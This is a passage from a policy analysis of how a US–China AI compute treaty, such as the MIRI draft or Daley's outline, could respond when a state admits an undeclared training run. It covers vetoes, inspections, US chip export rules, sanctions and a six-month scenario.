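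Scher and colleagues give sensible reasons for this arrangement. A small council can act quickly, no agreement would work without both countries, and requiring consensus makes it harder to weaken the rules under short-term political pressure. These are good reasons to use the arrangement for changing a threshold, but they are much less persuasive for judging a member that has broken the agreement.

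The obvious remedy is to take away the accused member's vote. The Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe set a precedent in January 1992, when it decided that it could act against a state guilty of gross violations without that state's consent. It suspended Yugoslavia that July. But the conference had dozens of members. If the Council has only two, taking away one member's vote leaves its rival as the sole judge, which neither the United States nor China is likely to accept. The remedy would be more practical if the Council expanded, as the draft allows.

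The agreement could also let challenge inspections proceed by default. The MIRI draft, which takes these inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention, requires the Council to approve each one. Under the convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the 41-member Executive Council vote to stop it within 12 hours. If the AI agreement used the convention's rule, an American request to inspect a Chinese site would proceed unless both countries objected. Each country would then have to open up to 20 sites a year at its rival's request, possibly including military ones. States have been wary of this power even in the chemical field, where no party requested a challenge inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

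### What the other member can do without a vote

Article X lets the other member partly get around the veto. The technical body must pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China, which each run their own verification effort. If China confessed, American analysts would see its declaration and the body's monitoring data, and could compare both with satellite images and whistleblowers' accounts. They could reach their own conclusion about a second site without China's agreement, but they would have no right to enter the site.

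The admitted site is easier to deal with. Once State A adds it to the register, Article VII obliges State A to accept continuous checks there without an inspection vote, as at any other declared cluster. If the technical body cannot confirm what the chips are doing, State A must switch them off, although a Council member could try to veto that decision.

Requiring both countries' consent can also work against the party that confessed. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve any monitored training run in writing before it starts, and either may refuse. A transfer of chip-making equipment needs the consent of both Council members. If China confessed, the United States could therefore hold up all of China's reportable training runs and imports of chip-making equipment until it was satisfied with China's account. China would probably refuse American runs in return. The resulting deadlock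 would halt training in both countries, which is a fairly tolerable outcome for an agreement intended to restrain AI.

The draft's treatment of force is harder to defend. A party that wants to inspect a building in a state with a Council seat needs that state's vote, but it can bomb the building without any vote. The Council reviews a Protective Action only afterwards, and an attacker with a Council seat could then veto any finding against itself. Scher and colleagues hope that the short deadlines in Article XI will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, but they acknowledge that no agreement can stop a party from doing what it thinks necessary for its own security.

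### Consequences agreed beforehand

Daley's test case avoids some of these problems by having the United States and China agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A jointly governed secretariat would compare records of chip use with chip inventories and request limited access if the evidence suggested a violation. Daley does not specify the breaches or the consequences, and his outline has no separate provision for a breach that a party admits.

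An agreed list of penalties would still be a good place to include a discount for early disclosure. The parties would negotiate the list before knowing which of them would break the rule, so each would have reason to choose terms it could accept. Under the MIRI draft, a Council member that confessed would have to negotiate its own penalty afterward, and it could veto the outcome.

A fixed list covers only the violations its drafters anticipated, and developers might find a way of training that it does not mention. Fixed penalties also make borderline measurements more contentious, because a small change in an estimate could move State A into a lower category.

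Scher and colleagues describe a similar arrangement as a step toward their own agreement. The United States and China would notify each other of major training runs before accepting limits on training or testing ways to verify those limits. The plan lists no consequences for a missed notification at that stage, so an early admission might go unpunished. That would at least give both governments some practice in making and receiving admissions.

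### Access to chips and markets

Some proposals would enforce an agreement by restricting a violator's trade. Robert Trager and colleagues, in *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), propose an international organisation that would certify whether each country's oversight of civilian AI meets agreed standards. Other countries could ban imports of goods made with the help of AI from uncertified countries, and restrict exports of specialised chips to them.

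The organisation would judge a government's oversight, not each company's behaviour. This approach could suit cases where a company had deceived its government. If the government's regulators found the hidden run, reported it and closed the gap, the confession would be evidence that oversight was working. The approach would not suit cases where the government had ordered the run itself, particularly for its armed forces, because the proposal covers only civilian AI.

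The MIRI draft also uses access to chips as an incentive. Sales between parties carry a presumption of approval, and sales to outsiders carry a presumption of denial. This benefit depends on membership, and a member that breaks the rules does not automatically lose it. The technical body must approve every transfer of AI chips and could hold up deliveries to State A, subject to the Council members' vetoes. An exporting country could also decline to sell, because the draft does not oblige anyone to supply chips.

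### The American chip rule of November 2026

The United States already controls part of the chip supply without needing anyone's vote. Chinese companies could not lawfully buy the most advanced American AI chips, but they appeared to be free to rent them in other countries. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became major importers as data centres there served Chinese customers. A rule that took effect on 19 November is meant to end this access. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) issued the rule and says that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it.

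Suppliers now need a licence for advanced chips that they know will go to a data centre that gives companies based in China or certain other countries access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that linked data centres count together. The MIRI draft puts one H100 at 15,840 of these units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s, and State A's cluster was 13 times that size. But a company that rented just under the limit for 90 days and ran the chips at 40 per cent of peak speed could still perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than twice what the MIRI draft allows.

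The rule also applies to chips already abroad. A data centre that starts to provide this much computing power to Chinese companies needs a licence, and those already doing so have until mid-February 2027 to obtain one. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) states that suppliers also need a licence if customers will use the rented chips to train models for companies in the listed countries. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that the United States may penalise governments that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting their exports to America.

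Most shipments of advanced chips to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand now need a licence as well. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if monthly reports to BIS list each transaction's product, quantity, destination and the companies involved. An agreement's secretariat could use records like these to check a party's chip register, if the US government agreed to share them.

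BIS decides on licences case by case, so the United States could in principle approve them while a country's declarations proved accurate and refuse them after a violation. At present, the United States restricts chip exports to China regardless of what China reports. Refusing licences would not affect the chips State A already had at home. Scher and colleagues note that AI chips typically last a few years, so suspending deliveries would weaken State A only gradually.

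The rule may not be legally secure either. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had advised that its regulations did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to extend its authority. A court might decide that BIS needed that bill. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals to Chinese companies, though not explicitly. American export authorities have long treated voluntary disclosure as a mitigating factor, so some data centre operators may have to decide whether to confess to something they believed was legal. A compute agreement could spare its parties that choice by defining rented compute from the start.

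If the United States were the party that confessed, China could withhold gallium, germanium and antimony. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China had suspended a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States, but that the suspension was due to expire later in November. The two countries' trade truce runs until 10 January. Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted. But both governments already use chips and minerals in a trade dispute, so either would find it hard to present a new restriction as a penalty for a missed report. A president might also trade the penalty away for concessions on something else.

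### Deterrence without a treaty

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals can restrain one another by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state that appeared close to dominating the others through AI could expect spying, then cyberattacks on its training runs and, if those failed, attacks on its data centres. The threat does not depend on a treaty or a court to enforce one.

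Deterrence through the threat of sabotage does not depend on a duty to report, so an admission has no formal effect. Admitting to a run could even be dangerous, since State A would be showing its rivals what to sabotage. A government that feared sabotage might still disclose a project to show that it was less ambitious than others suspected. The threat is much weaker after training, since State A may keep copies of the model elsewhere. Deterrence could discourage State A from starting a run, or frighten it into stopping one, but it would give State A little reason to admit to a run it had already finished.

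### Which penalties could the others use?

The table shows how the main penalties would work under the MIRI draft if State A were one of the two Council members.

| Penalty | Can the other member use it alone? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended chip deliveries | Yes, for chips it exports | State A keeps its existing chips |
| Closer monitoring | Only with its own intelligence; new access needs State A's consent | It may miss an undeclared site |
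| Less permitted training | Yes, by refusing to approve State A's medium-sized runs | It does not affect hidden clusters |
| Sanctions | Yes | They take time and also hurt the country that imposes them |
| Withdrawal | Yes, with 12 months' notice | The country that leaves must give up its own clusters |

Closer monitoring is the best response to a confession. It helps the other parties find out what State A has left out, and an honest government loses relatively little by accepting it. Suspending deliveries is a useful fallback if State A refuses. Sanctions would make more sense for a proven lie than for a voluntary report.

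Scher and colleagues mention two stronger devices that they left out of their draft. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's clusters, or require new chips to have locks that stop them working without regular approval from several governments. The locks are more relevant to unreported compute because they are built in at the factory and could stop chips in a hidden data centre, which a switch in a declared one would not affect. Both devices would make each country's AI industry depend on a rival's goodwill, and governments would worry that the rival might use them in an unrelated crisis.

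### State A's first six months

Suppose State A is one of the two powers and State B is the other. Under the MIRI draft, the first week goes fairly well. State A reports its finished training run and registers the site, and the technical body passes the information to State B. State B raises a formal concern and gets a written explanation within five days. Monitors arrive at the data centre State A admitted to and can check that its chips are not training another model.

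By the end of the first month, State B has learned that State A's chip dealer bought 60,000 chips, and it asks to inspect a building that might hold the other 50,000. State A withholds its consent in the Council, which stalls the investigation. State B can keep watching the building and refuse to approve State A's permitted training runs. In the third month, State A accepts a finding about the cluster it has admitted to, which it can hardly deny, but vetoes an order to surrender the chips.

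In the sixth month, the admitted site is under control, but the suspected site is still closed. State B has imposed its own sanctions. It can accept the uncertainty about the suspected site, offer State A something in return for access, or claim that it has enough evidence for a Protective Action.

Daley's design would face a different problem, because checking what a party admits could expose its secrets. Suppose the parties agree on a severe penalty for undeclared runs above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and a mild one for smaller runs above the reporting threshold. State A initially estimates its run at 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. In the first week, it says its chips ran at 38 per cent of peak speed, not 40, which lowers the total to 2.9 × 10²⁵. The secretariat needs detailed logs to test that claim, but State A objects that the logs would also reveal how its best laboratory trains models. Daley would have the monitoring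 system separate the evidence of compliance from such secrets, but he calls it "conjecture" whether this could work against a determined state.

The two governments might spend two or three months agreeing on what the secretariat may see. If the secretariat confirms the higher figure, State B can apply the severe penalty without another vote, provided the agreement leaves that decision to State B. The secretariat can also request access to the suspected second site, but State A can refuse without further penalty unless the parties have listed refusal as a separate breach with its own penalty. By the sixth month, State B's legislators may be demanding more inspections than the agreement allows. Daley expects domestic opponents to exploit this kind of uncertainty, and State A's confession would have given them a reason to do so.
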